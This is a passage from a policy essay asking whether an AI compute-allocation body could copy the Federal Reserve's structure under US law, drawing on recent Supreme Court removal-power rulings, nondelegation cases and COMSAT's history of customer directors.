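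Central bankers reply that the economy is too complex and changeable for a formula. Anthony and colleagues argue that this complexity is a reason not to trust a small group's judgment. They have a point about 2021, when the group's judgment was badly wrong. But the formula also requires judgment, because nobody can observe the output gap directly. If officials wrongly believed that the economy was 2 percent below its capacity, Taylor's formula would give 6 percent instead of 7 in the example above. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that a rule based on inflation alone would reduce it, though such a rule would probably stabilise the economy less well.

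If the FOMC broke the rule, it would only have to explain itself to Congress. The proposal is therefore less rigid than its critics suggest, and it would constrain the FOMC less than the word "rule" implies. It would suit interest rates, which officials can compare with the number a formula produces, but examiners could not have used a similar formula to decide when to get tough with Silicon Valley Bank.

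## Would American law let an AI body copy this structure?

Congress could give an AI body the basic structure of the Federal Reserve, with a public board in Washington above private regional corporations. It probably could not protect the board's members from dismissal, and it could not safely give people elected by AI companies a binding vote on government decisions. The Federal Reserve has both the protection and the vote, but the Supreme Court has upheld only the protection, for reasons that do not apply to computing power.

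### How most agencies lost their protection

Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the President but does not mention dismissing officials. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, from dismissal without cause. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and so not really executive. Congress later created many more agencies whose leaders the President could dismiss only for cause.

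In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision.

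Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution put one person in charge so that voters would know whom to blame. A President needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and he can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. The majority repeated an earlier ruling's warning that the "diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". This objection applies to shared control in general and resembles the complaint that nobody answered for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

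Under the majority's test, an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The FTC did this by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing companies in federal court. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting for the three liberal justices, answered that Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had relied on the old rule for over 90 years. In her view, they had good reason to want some decisions to depend more on expertise than on who held office.

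The majority left a few possible exceptions. Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, for instance by investigating and reporting. The Court did not decide whether judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court may keep their protection. It also left room for functions that officials have traditionally handled outside the executive branch, and named the Federal Reserve as a possible example. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except the part containing these reservations.

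### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The Court had already hinted at this exception in May 2025. Trump had dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris from a board that hears civil servants' appeals. Both argued that if they lost, the Federal Reserve's governors would lose their protection from dismissal too. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, a short emergency order, the Court let the dismissals stand for the time being. It rejected the comparison in one sentence, which called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the historical tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States.

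Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court had invented the exception. The order's only authority for it was a footnote in a 2020 case, where the Court had assumed for the sake of argument that the Federal Reserve might have a special historical status. Kagan thought the Federal Reserve's independence, like that of other agencies, rested largely on the 1935 decision.

On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the governors' protection in *Trump v. Cook*, about the President's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook. The three decisions give different weight to private ownership, monetary policy and history.

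| Ground for the exception | *Wilcox* (2025) | *Slaughter* (2026) | *Cook* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | "Quasi-private" | Not mentioned in the passage on the Federal Reserve | Helps to define "cause" and forms part of the historical background |
| Monetary policy | Not mentioned | Both early banks influenced it | The principle that connects the Federal Reserve to the early banks |
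| History | The tradition of the First and Second Banks | The same tradition | The main constitutional ground |

In *Cook*, the Supreme Court discussed private ownership mainly when it interpreted the Federal Reserve Act. The Act lets the President dismiss a governor "for cause" without defining the term. The government wanted the term to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to a short list of grounds found in other laws. The Court rejected both definitions and required a "substantial" reason, partly because Congress had set the Federal Reserve apart from ordinary politics. It cited the Reserve Banks' private ownership as one sign of this, along with the Federal Reserve's control of its own budget and the policy votes held by the Reserve Banks' representatives.

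The passage on the Constitution comes later and rests on history. The Court reasoned that the founders and their successors feared political control over money and kept both early banks independent of the President. It acknowledged that the Federal Reserve is far more powerful than either bank, but said what mattered was that the Federal Reserve remained faithful to the principle behind them, that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference".

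The exception therefore rests on history, and its limits depend on monetary policy. Private ownership gave it some support, because the early banks owed their independence to directors who answered to private stockholders. But private ownership would be a strange reason to protect the Federal Reserve's governors, who sit on its public side and own no bank stock. The phrase "quasi-private" appears in *Cook* only in a concurrence by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was quoting the government's lawyer. An AI body could not claim the exception just by selling stock to AI companies.

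### Objections from the dissenting justices

Justice Thomas argued that the comparison with the early banks fails because those banks had no government power and did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks. The Board of Governors, by contrast, writes rules for commercial banks, can bar individuals from the industry and can fine a bank up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. Thomas accepted that the Reserve Banks are private corporations, but he regarded the Board as an ordinary federal agency whose members the President may dismiss at will.

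This is a strong objection. The Board sets the fees that shops pay on debit-card purchases, a task that has little to do with the founders' fear of political control over money. The majority answered only that the tradition could develop along with the economy.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule in *Slaughter* and an exception to it in *Cook*. She also asked whether all the Federal Reserve's existing powers were close enough to monetary policy, or whether the Court was simply tolerating those that already existed. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor raised a similar problem, asking why the principle should stop at monetary policy if the founders knew that some decisions should be free of political interference.

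Although the vote in *Cook* was 5–4, only Justice Thomas would have let a President dismiss governors at will. The government had not challenged the for-cause rule itself, so Barrett and Justice Samuel Alito, whom Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, thought the Court should not have ruled on whether it was constitutional. Kavanaugh replied that if the Court had stayed silent, people would have wondered after *Slaughter* whether the President could immediately replace several governors, and that this uncertainty alone could have harmed the economy.

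### What the rulings mean for a new board

A compute-allocation body would refuse chips to some companies and presumably punish others for breaking its conditions. These powers closely fit the *Slaughter* test for executive power. The most similar existing agency may be the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters to use a limited supply of radio frequencies. In his concurrence, Gorsuch treated the airwaves as one of the fields over which the President would now have more control.

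A board could avoid that result only if it fit an exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts might look for founding-era parallels when officials outside the Federal Reserve claim protection from removal. Slaughter's side had already offered three early bodies as parallels, including one that oversaw the Mint and another that managed the national debt. The majority was unpersuaded because the President could remove their members from that work. It is hard to think of a better founding-era precedent for a board that allocates computer chips.

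Congress could try to use the Federal Reserve's exception by giving the Board of Governors the job of allocating compute. But the Court warned in a footnote in *Cook* that its ruling did not cover new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, proposes an AI regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). It would have perhaps five members and could write rules, demand reports from AI companies, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. Sunstein sees a good argument for making the commission independent but thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress has the power to do so. That seems right, because the Court in *Slaughter* classified writing rules and imposing penalties as executive powers.

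As a substitute, Sunstein suggests the President could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, though breaking it might be politically embarrassing. The Federal Reserve has similar customs, some of which have failed under pressure. A new commission would have no history of presidential restraint to draw on, and the promise would not bind the next President.

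Congress would also take a risk by relying on a for-cause rule alone. When the Court finds such a rule unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that rule and leaves the rest of the law in force. If Congress gave an AI board sweeping control over chips because it trusted the board to be independent, and a court then removed the protection, the President would control an institution that Congress might never have created for him. Gorsuch points out that taking such powers back could require two thirds of both houses, because a President would probably veto the bill. Congress could guard against this by writing the law so that the board loses its powers if its members lose their protection from removal.

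### Other ways to restrain the President

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several tools that Congress still has. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can require a minimum number of members to be present before a board acts, or more than a simple majority for a decision.

Suppose an AI board had five members, no more than three of them from one party, and needed four votes to act. A President who dismissed the two opposition members would leave three loyal ones, and the board could not act until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. These rules would make it harder for him to use the board for his own ends, but he could still shut it down whenever he liked. If companies needed the board's approval to get chips, a shutdown could do as much harm as a bad decision.

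Lower-ranking officials might still be protected from dismissal. In 1886 and 1988, the Court upheld limits on dismissing "inferior officers", who work under a superior the President appoints. Congress might therefore be able to protect a technical director chosen by the Commerce Secretary. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the reasoning in *Slaughter* puts this protection in doubt, and the President could still dismiss the Secretary at will.

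If the Supreme Court eventually lets the Tax Court's judges keep their protection from removal, Congress could also create a similar tribunal to hear appeals from companies that had been refused chips. Its judges could correct an unlawful refusal, but they would not decide how many chips to release.

Even a board that the President fully controlled could face a constitutional challenge if its instructions from Congress were vague. Gorsuch wants the Court to stop Congress from handing its lawmaking power to agencies, and one of his examples of this is the instruction to license broadcasters according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity". He wrote only for himself, but a law that told a board to allocate chips "in the public interest" would be open to the same objection. A law that listed the factors to consider and their order of priority would be easier to defend.

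### Could companies elect voting members?

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, companies cannot appoint federal officers. The President appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. For inferior officers, Congress can give the choice to the President alone, the head of a department or a court.

The rule applies to anyone who holds a continuing government position and exercises significant authority. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to the Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had chosen four of the commission's six voting members, and the Court held that a commission appointed this way could not enforce the law. An AI board with five presidential appointees and four members elected by AI companies would probably fail for the same reason. Although the four would be a minority, each would vote on who received chips.

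The Federal Reserve seems to break this rule, because Reserve Bank presidents vote on interest rates without being chosen by the President or confirmed by the Senate. In the 1980s two senators sued over these votes, and a federal appeals court dismissed both cases without deciding whether the arrangement was lawful. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court mentioned the votes as evidence of the Federal Reserve's independence from politics, but nobody had asked it to rule on how the bank presidents are chosen. One possible defence is that the Board of Governors must approve each bank president, which might count as appointment by the head of a department.

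An AI body could use the same approach, with companies nominating candidates and a department head deciding which ones to appoint. Congress could also require some members to have worked in the industry. But these members would be federal officers, so criminal law would bar a serving executive from decisions affecting their own finances unless they got a waiver. Companies could get people who understand their business onto the board, but they could not count on those people to represent them.

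### When can a private body make binding decisions?

Congress could avoid the Appointments Clause by leaving the industry members in a private organisation. That arrangement would be subject to the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars private parties from exercising government power without adequate government control.

The doctrine's best-known case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of most of the nation's coal, together with representatives of most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down, objecting that it gave some businesses power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which local boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission made the decisions. A private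 body may therefore help regulate its own industry if a public agency has the final say.

The litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, is especially relevant to a body whose members compete with one another. Most Amtrak trains run on tracks owned by freight railroads. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write punctuality standards together. Under these standards, a freight railroad that delayed passenger trains could face penalties. If the two could not agree on the standards, an arbitrator could settle the dispute.

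The freight railroads argued that Congress had given a private company power over them. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, even though its statute said it was not a government agency, because the government owned most of its stock, appointed most of its board and closely supervised its work. But in 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the arrangement denied the freight railroads due process, because Amtrak had its own commercial interests and was helping to regulate companies that competed with it for space on the tracks. Two years later the court decided that removing the arbitrator solved this problem, because Amtrak could then not act without the Railroad Administration's agreement.

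An AI developer that voted on its rivals' supply of chips would be in much the same position as Amtrak. Making the body public would not remove this conflict of interest, so under the 2018 ruling Congress would also need to give a neutral agency the power to reject the body's decisions.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the same appeals court blocked FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, from expelling a brokerage until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the expulsion. FINRA was using a fast-track process that would have let the expulsion take effect before that review. Expulsion could have put the firm out of business, so a later victory might have been worthless. Cutting off a developer's chips in the middle of a training run could raise the same objection.

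Horse racing has produced the most direct disagreement between courts. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of safety and anti-doping rules, under the FTC's supervision. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC could reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them. Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the whole amended scheme, but in 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted only the rule-making part. It rejected enforcement because the private authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC could step in.

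In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the rulings from the Fifth and Eighth Circuits and told both courts to reconsider. Three days earlier, in a case about telephone subsidies, it had approved a private company's role in running a federal fund because the company advised the government, which made the decisions. That reasoning helps private bodies that draft rules more than those that investigate and punish. The Court's order to reconsider did not settle how early a supervisor must be able to intervene.

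### Does a private board escape the President?

Mark Thomas argues that the private board of his proposed AI self-regulatory organization would be "beyond presidential removal power". He is probably right that the President could not dismiss its governors.

Courts usually treat a corporation as part of the government if Congress created it by a special law, for public purposes, and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The governors in Mark Thomas's proposal would mostly choose their own successors, subject only to a government veto. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit used this test to decide that the horse-racing authority was private and that the Appointments Clause did not apply to its directors.

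But calling the board private would not be enough. Congress described the board that oversees company auditors as a private nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appointed its members. When the Supreme Court heard a challenge to that board in 2010, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court struck down part of its members' protection from dismissal. Congress would therefore need to keep the supervisor from choosing the AI board's governors. Having Congress name the first governors in the law, which is one of Mark Thomas's options, would repeat the mistake in *Buckley* if a court later treated the board as governmental.

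Some judges might go further. In an earlier stage of the FINRA case, Judge Justin Walker argued that FINRA's hearing officers exercise significant executive power and may therefore need to be under the President's control. *Slaughter* could strengthen his argument, since an organisation that enforces federal safety rules against AI developers looks much like one that executes a mandate against private parties. The majority's examples of chartered bodies without executive power, which included the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, have far less power over others.

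Even if the board survived these challenges, the President could control it indirectly by dismissing the supervisor's leaders until he found some who would do what he wanted. Those leaders could then reject the board's rules, write replacements, veto new governors or refuse to approve the budget. To limit the damage, Mark Thomas would confine the supervisor's changes to listed subjects, require public comment and a reasoned explanation, and let courts review disputes.

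Those safeguards are useful, but they conflict with the private nondelegation doctrine. The more a law restricts the supervisor, the easier it is for a developer to argue that private parties have the final say. *Slaughter* probably prevents Congress from solving this by making the supervisor independent. The board would keep its staff, its right to propose rules first and its freedom to criticise the President in public. It could not put a rule into force against his wishes, whereas five Reserve Bank presidents can sometimes outvote his appointees on interest rates.

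### Agency, private body or mixed corporation?

| Legal form | Industry's part | The President's control | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Advises and suggests candidates | Can dismiss the board's members | A court removes any for-cause protection |
| Supervised private body | Elects directors and drafts rules | Can dismiss the supervisor's leaders | The supervisor has too little power, or a court treats the body as governmental |
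| Mixed corporation | Owns shares and elects some directors | Appoints the other directors | Company-elected directors exercise government power |

A federal agency would have the clearest authority. It could refuse chips to a company, enforce its decision and act quickly in an emergency, subject to court review. Voters could also hold the President responsible for what it did. But Congress would be giving up the agency's political independence, although quorums, voting rules and Senate confirmation could delay political control.

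A supervised private body would have the advantages in pay and speed that Mark Thomas describes, but it would be poorly suited to allocation, because a public official would have to approve every important refusal. If the supervisor had to review each large order of chips, the private body would do little more than prepare the file. The arrangement makes more sense for safety standards, which the supervisor can approve once and the private body can then apply to many companies.

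The mixed corporation looks most like the Federal Reserve but is the hardest to make work. If the government permanently appointed most of the directors, courts would probably treat the corporation as governmental. Any vote on a binding decision by the directors whom companies elected would then raise a problem under the Appointments Clause. If companies elected most of the directors, the corporation would probably be private and would need a supervisor. Congress could separate the two groups, as it did in 1913, by putting a public board above private regional corporations. The regional corporations could inspect data centres and recommend allocations, but the board would have to make the decisions, and the President could dismiss its members.

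A mixed corporation would have a better legal case if it only bought chips and rented out time on them. Justice Thomas, the strongest critic of the Federal Reserve's exception, distinguished the First Bank partly by quoting Alexander Hamilton's assurance that its powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property". A chip corporation might use the same argument to keep directors elected by companies, though no court has tested it. The argument would be weaker if Congress forced manufacturers to sell to the corporation first or barred other buyers. Without such privileges, the corporation would control access only to its own chips and could not stop developers from buying chips elsewhere.

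## What changes when the body allocates computing power instead of money?

A corporation that only bought chips and rented out time on them might be able to keep directors elected by AI companies. Whether it should depends on what those directors would decide. The Federal Reserve, which member banks help to run, can create as much money as it chooses, whereas a chip corporation's directors would be dividing a limited supply of computing power that their own companies wanted.

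### Money is easier to make than chips

When a Reserve Bank lends to a commercial bank, it credits that bank's account with reserves, which cost almost nothing to create. Lending to one bank does not leave less for the next. A banker on the board therefore gains little if the Reserve Bank refuses to lend to a competitor, unless the competitor fails as a result. In a chip corporation, refusing one company would leave more chips for the others.

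A central bank can also calm a panic by promising to lend as much as sound banks need. A body that allocates chips could release the ones it had in storage, but after that everyone would have to wait for factories to make more.

Keeping chips in reserve is expensive too. Suppose a body held 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each and lost a third of their value in a year. Leaving them idle for six months would waste about $500 million. Renting them out in the meantime would recover some of the money.

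However, the Federal Reserve has not always had unlimited money. The 1913 Act required the Reserve Banks to hold gold worth at least 40 percent of the notes they issued, so Congress once divided control over a limited resource between bankers and officials. The result was discouraging because when gold ran short in the banking crisis of early 1933, several Reserve Banks refused to help the others.

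A fixed number of chips also does more work each year as algorithms improve. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that algorithms become about 400 percent more efficient annually. At that rate, a developer that received no new chips could still train much more capable models a year later. Several central banks had a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s when they tried to control inflation by limiting the quantity of money and found that its link to spending kept shifting. Most central banks now set an interest rate instead. The equivalent for AI would be a tax on advanced chips, and companies could buy as many as they could afford. Officials would not have to choose among buyers, but the richest developers would find the tax easiest to pay.

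### Nobody publishes a monthly figure for safe progress

Since 1977 the law has required the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Since 2012 the FOMC has defined stable prices as 2 percent inflation. Government statisticians publish inflation and unemployment figures every month, so critics can compare the results with the goals.

A body that allocated chips might aim for safe progress in AI, which has no agreed measure. Ball points out that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. People also have competing goals for AI governance. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists more than ten, including national security, free enterprise, safety and a fair sharing of benefits, and concludes that no structure can fully achieve them all.

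This uncertainty would help an industry director who wanted more chips for his company. He could argue that the company should grow faster because it took safety more seriously than its rivals. He might be sincere, and even right, but the public would have no figure to check his claim against. Sastry and colleagues call allocation "a blunt tool" because it depends on knowing in advance which companies or projects will do good or harm. Most large users of computing power will do some of both.

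The Federal Reserve also does some of its work without a numerical target. No monthly figure shows whether its examiners are strict enough with banks. Bank supervision therefore shows that a body can function without a clear measure of success. But it does not support giving industry votes, because Congress gave supervisory policy to the governors alone.

A chip body could also choose narrower, measurable goals, such as the share of its chips in data centres that had passed a security inspection. Such measures can become outdated quickly. Ball notes that many rules for frontier models apply only above a certain size. Their drafters did not foresee reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run, so the rules would have missed some models that were plainly at the frontier.

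### Few members, all of them rivals

A Reserve Bank can have dozens of members, while a body that allocates chips might have only four or five, each with its own director. A bank would gain little from delaying one of its many competitors, but a frontier developer with three serious rivals could gain a great deal if one of them had to postpone a training run.

Having few members also has advantages. Ball argues that the government can oversee frontier AI without a huge increase in staff because so few companies build it. The members would also watch one another closely, and a company that suspected a rival of exaggerating its needs would have good reason to report it. But this rivalry would not protect companies outside the body, because all the members could gain by favouring one another over outsiders, much as the New York Clearing House helped its own banks in 1907 and turned away the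 Knickerbocker Trust.

The best evidence that users can share a limited resource fairly comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed successfully, some of them for centuries. Successful groups had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitored its use and gave small penalties before large ones. Most of the people affected by the rules could help change them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her findings to AI, including shared computing power.

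A chip body run by its largest customers would fail that last test because smaller customers would be left out of its decisions. Ostrom's work therefore supports giving users a say only if that includes universities, startups and other small customers.

### Dividing 100,000 chips

The FOMC sets one target for short-term interest rates. A higher rate hurts some businesses more than others, and housebuilders usually suffer early, but the committee does not decide which builders get loans. A body that allocates computing power would decide how much each company gets, and it would publish, or at least keep, a list of those amounts.

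The Federal Reserve also chooses among companies at times, most obviously when it lends in an emergency or suspends a bank's access to loans. The governors make those decisions, and bankers have no vote on them. It is therefore a precedent for a public board that chooses among companies, but not for letting the companies vote on the choice.

A hypothetical example shows what such votes could be worth. A body has 100,000 chips to release and orders for 160,000. Its four member companies have ordered 120,000, and outsiders have ordered 40,000.

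| Rule | Members receive | Outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the same share of every order | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Fill 75 percent of members' orders first | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Fill outsiders' orders first | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Fill the same share of every order, after members double theirs | About 85,700 | About 14,300 |

If all buyers are treated equally, each receives 62.5 percent of its order. Putting members first moves 15,000 chips from outsiders to members, which gives members a fifth more and outsiders three fifths less compared with equal treatment. The directors could do this without naming any company, for example by giving priority to buyers with a record of running large data centres securely. That could be a sensible safety rule, but four of the people voting for it would work for companies that stood to gain.

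In the last row, members gain an advantage without a vote, so removing industry directors would not fix the problem. If members order twice what they need and outsiders order honestly, a rule of equal shares gives members almost as much as a rule that openly favours them.

Governments could also abuse an allocation by using chips to choose a winner, even if no company had a seat on the board. In one version of Bostrom's plan, governments back a single AI company and help it by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. He takes no position on whether one leading company would be better than several.

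### When a public seat is empty

Suppose the body's board has five government appointees and four industry members. All four industry members want the rule that puts members first, while most of the appointees want equal shares.

| Appointees in office | Appointees who side with industry | Vote on putting members first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Fails 4–5 |
| 5 | 1 | Passes 5–4 |
| 4 | 0 | Ties 4–4 |
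| 4 | 1 | Passes 5–3 |
| 3 | 0 | Passes 4–3 |

The public appointees have a working majority only when every seat is filled and they all agree. If the industry members vote together, they need one appointee to join them to form a majority. On a full FOMC, the five Reserve Bank presidents would need two governors to do the same, and none of those presidents works for a commercial bank.

A tie would defeat both the proposal to put members first and a proposal for equal shares. If the law then kept last year's rule in force, whoever had benefited from it would want the deadlock to continue. If the law required a new vote before anyone could receive chips, the companies that already had the most would suffer least.

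A President who favoured the industry could therefore help it by leaving a seat empty. Congress could give the government seven seats instead of five. Industry would then need two allies to win a vote, and one vacancy would still leave a public majority of 6–4. But the Senate would have more nominees to confirm, and several vacancies at once would bring the problem back. Congress could also make equal shares the automatic rule in a deadlock. That would stop either side from gaining by stalling, but the body could not withhold chips from a dangerous project during a deadlock.

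### The satellite company whose customers sat on its board

In 1962 the United States created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), with a board very similar to this one, to build an international satellite network with foreign partners. Its main American customers would be carriers, the companies that handled telephone calls and telegraph messages. Some carriers also owned undersea cables, which competed with satellites.

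The U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* made COMSAT a private, for-profit corporation and reserved half its stock for carriers. Of its fifteen directors, the President appointed three with the Senate's consent, carriers that owned stock elected six, and the other stockholders elected six. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, which kept AT&T, by far the largest carrier, from choosing all six.

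The company sold its shares in 1964, and 163 carriers bought half of them, according to COMSAT (1978). AT&T chose three directors and ITT, an international telegraph company, chose two. The sixth carrier director came from Hawaiian Telephone. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), the company's corporate secretary recalled that these directors represented its main competitors, customers and owners at once.

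By themselves, the President's three appointees could not have restrained the carriers, and at least one had ties to big business. The White House (1975) announced another term for a former chairman of General Motors. Congress relied more on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Act required the FCC to ensure that every authorised carrier had fair access to the satellites, and to regulate how COMSAT divided their capacity among users. Customers could therefore help to run the company, while a public agency had authority over how capacity was allocated.

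The carriers were useful at the start. Breslow had heard that European telephone authorities doubted the new company until AT&T told them it was serious and would use the satellites. Horace Moulton, AT&T's general counsel and one of its three directors, said the share sale would have failed if AT&T had not agreed to underwrite half of it. A chip body might need similar help to recruit engineers or persuade manufacturers to cooperate. That would justify involving AI companies in setting up the body but would be a weak reason to give them permanent votes.

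Former directors disagreed about how much the arrangement affected the board. Two 1985 interviews by the COMSAT History Project record their views. In *Interview with Horace Moulton*, Moulton said AT&T's directors were "wholly supportive" and could not recall acting for AT&T's competitive advantage. In *Interview with Ted Westfall*, the ITT executive said there was "no question" that carrier directors had a conflict of interest. COMSAT wanted to sell services directly to the carriers' customers, and Westfall was fighting this before the FCC while he sat on COMSAT's board. He and other carrier directors left the room when the board discussed such matters.

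Both men were remembering events from about twenty years earlier. Westfall is more convincing about the conflict, because he was admitting something awkward about his own position. He also explained that recusal made a seat less valuable, because ITT had no say in the policies it cared about most and he found it easier to argue with COMSAT's managers as an outsider. On his advice, ITT sold its shares for about three times what it had paid.

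As the carriers sold their stock, Congress reduced their role. An amendment of March 1969, reprinted by Japan's space agency, JAXA, tied the carriers' board seats to their holdings. They kept six seats while they owned at least 45 percent of the stock, but would have three if they owned between 25 and 35 percent, and none if they owned less than 8 percent.

AT&T still owned 29 percent of COMSAT in 1972, when the FCC was deciding who could offer satellite services within the United States. COMSAT planned to lease satellite capacity to AT&T and also to join two other companies in a venture that would compete with AT&T. The FCC approved both plans that December, on conditions reported in COMSAT News (1973), the company's magazine. AT&T had to replace its three directors on COMSAT's board with people who had never had ties to AT&T. COMSAT had to adopt procedures to keep those directors out of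 decisions about the competing venture. If AT&T wanted to offer competitive services by satellite, it had to sell its COMSAT stock. The FCC said the reasons for letting AT&T own part of COMSAT no longer applied, and that the two companies now needed "maximum independence from each other".

AT&T sold all its COMSAT shares in 1973. By 1977 carriers owned less than 1 percent of the company, too little to elect any board members under the 1969 rule. The public seats lasted longer. In March 1990 President Bush nominated the head of a medical university for another term (*Nomination of James B. Edwards To Be a Member of the Board*, 1990). In 2000 the U.S. Congress ended the Act's rules on COMSAT's board and stock.

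COMSAT shows that a company can function with its customers on the board, at least while a regulator protects the other customers. It also shows that the arrangement becomes unstable once the company and its customers compete directly. The FCC took about eight years to conclude that AT&T's people had to leave the board, but frontier developers would be competing for the same chips from the body's first day.

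### Changes to the design, and what they would cost

**Recusal** is the smallest change. Making an industry member leave when the board discussed his own company's order would not be enough, because he would still vote on his rivals' orders, and any chip they lost could go to his company. All the industry members would have to leave whenever the board divided a limited supply.

The appointees would then decide alone, without the people who knew most about how developers use chips. In the hypothetical board of nine, an empty public seat would leave only four members to decide. If the law required five to be present, the board could not act, so Congress would need to set a lower minimum for these votes. The companies might also lose interest, as ITT did. Their members could still vote on general rules, which can be worth as much as a favourable allocation.

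Congress could avoid these problems by giving companies advisory seats without votes. The board could ask for their advice in writing and publish it, except for commercial secrets, so that rivals and outsiders could reply. Small customers could have advisory seats too. But companies without votes would feel less committed to the body's decisions and might fight more of them in court or in Congress. Advisory members could also learn the board's plans early and, like the Federal Reserve's banking advisers, might benefit from regular contact with officials.

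**Published allocation rules** would limit favouritism by appointees as well as companies. The board would adopt a formula before it saw the orders and apply it to everyone. To discourage over-ordering, it could require a deposit that companies would lose if they left chips unused. Deposits would be hardest on startups with little cash, so the board might charge less for small orders. Large developers might then split their orders among subsidiaries, so the staff would have to check who owned each buyer.

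A formula could also protect a share for newcomers. The FCC considered how to do this in an order of June 1972, which JAXA also reprints. AT&T could have filled much of a new satellite at once, while smaller carriers would need capacity gradually. But capacity held back for the smaller carriers might go to waste, because a satellite has a short life. The FCC decided that COMSAT, or any other wholesaler that served AT&T, should propose a formula, which the FCC would approve or replace before it authorised the satellites. It revised the order that December and let COMSAT lease capacity to AT&T under a long-term agreement.

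A chip body could reduce the waste by renting out the newcomers' share for a few weeks at a time. Large developers would pay less for these short leases, because they could lose the chips in the middle of a training run. The formula would also need exceptions for emergencies, and each exception would give back to officials some of the discretion the formula was meant to remove.

A **separate appeal body**, with no members from the board or the industry, could hear complaints from companies that received too little. It would need a reserve of chips to give to companies that won their appeals. If the board in the earlier example had favoured its members, outsiders would have lost 15,000 chips, and a reserve of 5,000 would have replaced only a third of them. A larger reserve would leave fewer chips for the initial allocation.

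Appeals would also have to be fast, since an order to deliver chips a year later would be of little use to a startup that had run out of money. Garrido-Merchán includes quick, cheap ways to settle disputes among the features of Ostrom's successful groups. But quick hearings leave less time to examine technical evidence, and large developers can afford to produce a lot of it. If an appeal suspended other companies' deliveries, a developer could file one simply to delay a rival. If deliveries continued during the appeal, the chips a company should have received might already be in use by another company when the appeal was decided.
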